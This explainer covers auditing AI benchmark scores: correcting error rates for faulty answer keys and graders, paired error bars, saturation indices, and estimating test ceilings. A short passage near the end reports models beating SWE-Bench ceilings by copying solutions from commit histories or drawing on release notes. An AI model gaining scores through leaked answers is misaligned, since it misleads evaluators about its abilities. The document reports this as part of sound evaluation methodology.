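Training a guard on labels for a different task can do much more harm. Mishra and colleagues tested whether five existing guards, several of them built to flag prompts, could identify harmful responses. Only 6–50% of their flags were correct. Training on response labels raised this to 58–75%.

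These results may be too favourable because Gemini labelled both the training and the test responses. If the guard learned Gemini's mistakes, the test would count them as correct. The human-labelled pairs could be a more independent test if the developers kept them out of training, but the guard's score would still depend on which of the two annotators' labels they used.

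## Combining the estimates into a reported result

After an audit, the evaluator has to combine several separate counts into one error rate with a range. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and the grader marks 80 answers wrong, a raw error rate of 8%. Experts review all 80 against sources and give each one a single verdict:

| Verdict on the failed answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 40 |
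| The model was right and the key was wrong | 18 |
| The question was ambiguous | 12 |
| The grader rejected an answer that matched a correct key | 10 |

Half of the failures weren't model errors, so the failures alone suggest a true error rate of 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The experts also check a random 200 of the 920 answers that passed and find that 4 are wrong. Two matched a wrong key, and the grader accepted the other two by mistake. At that rate, about 18 of the 920 passing answers are wrong.

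corrected error = (real errors among failures + passes × undeserved share)/(questions − ambiguous questions)

= (40 + 920 × 4/200)/(1,000 − 12) = 58.4/988 = 5.9%

The 12 ambiguous questions leave the total because a mark on them doesn't show whether the model knew the fact.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that works with small counts, puts the undeserved share between 0.8% and 5.0%. The corrected error is then between 4.8% and 8.7%, so it could exceed the raw 8%. If the experts had checked 600 passes and found 12 undeserved, the range would narrow to between 5.1% and 7.3%.

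This range describes the error on these 1,000 questions. If the questions represent a larger pool, sampling variation widens the range to about 4.4% to 9.1%.

For simplicity, the calculation also assumes that the experts found no ambiguous questions among the passes. If they had found three in the sample of 200, about 14 more questions would have been removed from the total, and the estimate would have risen only to 6.0%. Real tests may contain many more ambiguous questions. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had experts review 1,000 images from ImageNet, a photograph collection, that an automatic check had not flagged. The experts found label problems in 16%, but only 3.2% had one clear correction. In 9.1%, two labels both fitted the image.

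### Rules for combining error sources

Reviewing failures alone can only lower the error rate, because nobody looks for mistakes in the model's favour. In the example, this gave 4% instead of 5.9%.

Adding the rate of faulty questions to the rate of grading errors can also distort the result, because it counts some failures twice. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, describe a geometry problem whose figure was missing from the dataset. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the grader marked the reply wrong. This failure would appear in both an audit of the questions and an audit of the grader.

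The simplest way to avoid double counting is to give each answer one verdict and record the causes separately. An answer is a real error if it would still be wrong after fixing every problem with the question, key and grader. An evaluator who has already corrected the score for the grader's error rates shouldn't also subtract the 10 grader mistakes.

The evaluator also shouldn't subtract a floor estimated under different scoring rules. Suppose an older audit of this test used exact matching and found a floor of 6%. Subtracting that from 8% gives 2%, which looks plausible but is far too low, because the current grader accepts many correct answers that exact matching rejected.

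Subtraction can mislead even when the rules match. The two undeserved passes that matched a wrong key suggest that about 9 more keys are wrong among the 920 passes. A model that knew every answer would be marked wrong on those 9 questions and on the 18 already found. It might also lose about 10 marks to grader mistakes and 6 on the ambiguous questions. Its measured error would then be about 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%, assuming none of the 40 real errors also had a wrong key.

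The real model's raw error is 3.7 points above that floor, which is how much its measured score could still improve. Its corrected error, which is how often the model is wrong, is 5.9%. The second figure is larger mainly because the test gave the model credit for some wrong answers.

### When a shared floor cancels

If two models fail exactly the same faulty questions, the faults don't change which model leads, but they shrink the gap. With 42% of questions faulty, a 10-point lead on the sound questions would be a 5.8-point lead across all questions.

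FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, together 42% of the original 350. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but the ranking stayed broadly similar.

The ranking can reverse if one model has learned the key's mistakes. Here is an invented case with 30 wrong keys in 1,000 questions:

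| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 970 questions with correct keys | 40 | 50 |
| Marked wrong on the 30 with wrong keys | 30 | 5 |
| Raw error | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Actually wrong on those 30 | 0 | 25 |
| True error | 4.0% | 7.5% |

Northcutt and colleagues found a pattern like this among 34 image classifiers. On the mislabelled images with a clear correction, the large model NASNet fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small model ResNet-18 rose from last to first. These images were only 2.9% of the cleaned test set, so the overall ranking hardly changed.

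The method itself causes part of this reversal, because an answer that matches the original label can't also match the corrected one. ResNet-18 probably also had an advantage because the proposed corrections came from the predictions of ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture.

Graders can treat models unequally too. Ballon and colleagues gave 4,181 mathematics problems to five models and scored the answers with two graders:

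| Grader | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.9% | 86.9% |

Two mathematicians examined 100 cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. After they set aside faulty problems, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. Gemini's lead is therefore probably the correct result, although the mathematicians didn't check the same kind of disagreement for Gemini and Kimi. The 95% intervals around Omni-Judge's two scores don't overlap, which would have made an order that is probably wrong look certain.

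### Error bars and paired comparisons

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score and comparing models question by question. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the grader marks 80 of the first model's answers wrong and 60 of the second's. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.2, so the second model's lead could be due to chance.

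But the models fail many of the same questions. Let b be the number that only the first model fails, c the number that only the second fails, and n the number of questions. Then

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

If both models fail 45 questions, b is 35 and c is 15. The standard error is 0.7 points and the interval is 0.6 to 3.4, so the second model's lead is now fairly clear.

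The 50 questions on which the models received different marks are also the best place to start a review. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 8 of the 35 questions that only the first model failed. The first model was right on those 8, and the second passed only because it gave the same wrong answer as the key. Correcting each one adds a pass for the first model and removes one from the second, so the second model's lead shrinks from 20 questions to 4. The experts should then sample the questions on which the models received the same mark, because an undeserved pass there can hide a further difference.

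Some of the remaining noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the noise due to the choice of questions and finds that it is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of models that solve about half the problems needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing and repeated answers typically reduce this to 2 to 4 points. Repeated answers don't lower the error floor, though, because an error in the answer key affects every attempt.

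When questions come in related groups, such as several about one document, error bars that ignore the grouping are too narrow. In Miller's data, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and grouped calculations.

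Test size matters as well. With typical assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 1,000 independent questions.

### Judging a claim of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the test's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated.

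One saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two models score the same, the index is 1. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. But the method treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index would also be near 1 if the top five models all scored about 40%.

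The index also depends heavily on how it treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions. If the top five models score between 90% and 92% on 1,000 questions, the index is 0.93, which counts as very high. Without the square root, it would be 0.09, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

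An audit gives a better answer because it estimates the ceiling separately from the models' scores. In the worked example, the floor is about 4.3%, with a range of 3.7% to 6.7% from the check of passes. If several models were stuck at 8% error, they would have stagnated above the floor. Inoshita's rule is to assert only what holds at the cautious end of every range. Under that rule, this test could be called saturated only if the best model's error were close to 3.7%.

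An audit can explain a plateau in scores, as with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults. If no model could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be at most 84%, just above the best score. Epoch AI had earlier called the test's error rate "relatively low".

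### When a score exceeds the ceiling

OpenAI next recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. This suggests a ceiling of about 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%.

A wrong estimate of the ceiling explains part of the excess. Human reviewers classed 34.1% of the tasks as broken, but for 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault they chose most often was a test that let incomplete solutions pass. Such faults raise scores, so these tasks shouldn't be subtracted from the ceiling, which would then be about 75%. Some of the other broken tasks may be passable by luck, for example when a model happens to use a function name that the test requires but the instructions never mention.

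Ceiling estimates can be much further off than this. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives 7% as the original estimate of the share of faulty problems, a sixth of what the later review found.

Leaked answers are another possible cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning drew on release notes to identify a parameter that the task never mentioned.

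A model that repeats several of the answer key's typos, such as 1913 for 1931, was probably trained on the key. But if the key copied a wrong year from a popular website, the model may have learned the mistake from the same site.

Testing whether a score exceeds the ceiling is hard when the ceiling is uncertain. In the worked example, a measured error of 4% would be below the estimated floor but within its range. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) avoid this problem in *CapBencher* by building a known ceiling into the test. For example, they ask for the answer plus or minus 1 and publish one of the two results, chosen at random, as the label. Without access to the published labels, directly or through repeated scoring, no model can expect to score above 50%. On 1,000 such questions, 527 correct answers would be significantly above that ceiling at the 5% level.

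One experiment combined three models by trial and error, using only the test's overall score as feedback. The original models scored about 40%, and the combination scored 56.5%. However, the method makes scores less precise. On GSM8K, it raised the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy from about 1.1 to 2.7 points.

### What a report should state

- The raw error rate, the number of questions, the test version, and the rules for tools, scoring and abstention.
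- The grader, its sensitivity and specificity, and which class is positive.
- How many failures and passes people reviewed, how they chose them, and the count for each verdict.
- The corrected error rate, its range, the sources of uncertainty that the range covers, and the treatment of ambiguous questions.
- For a comparison, the paired difference with its standard error, any grouping of questions, and evidence on whether faults affected the models equally.
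- The estimated floor, how the evaluator obtained it, and any signs of leaked answers.
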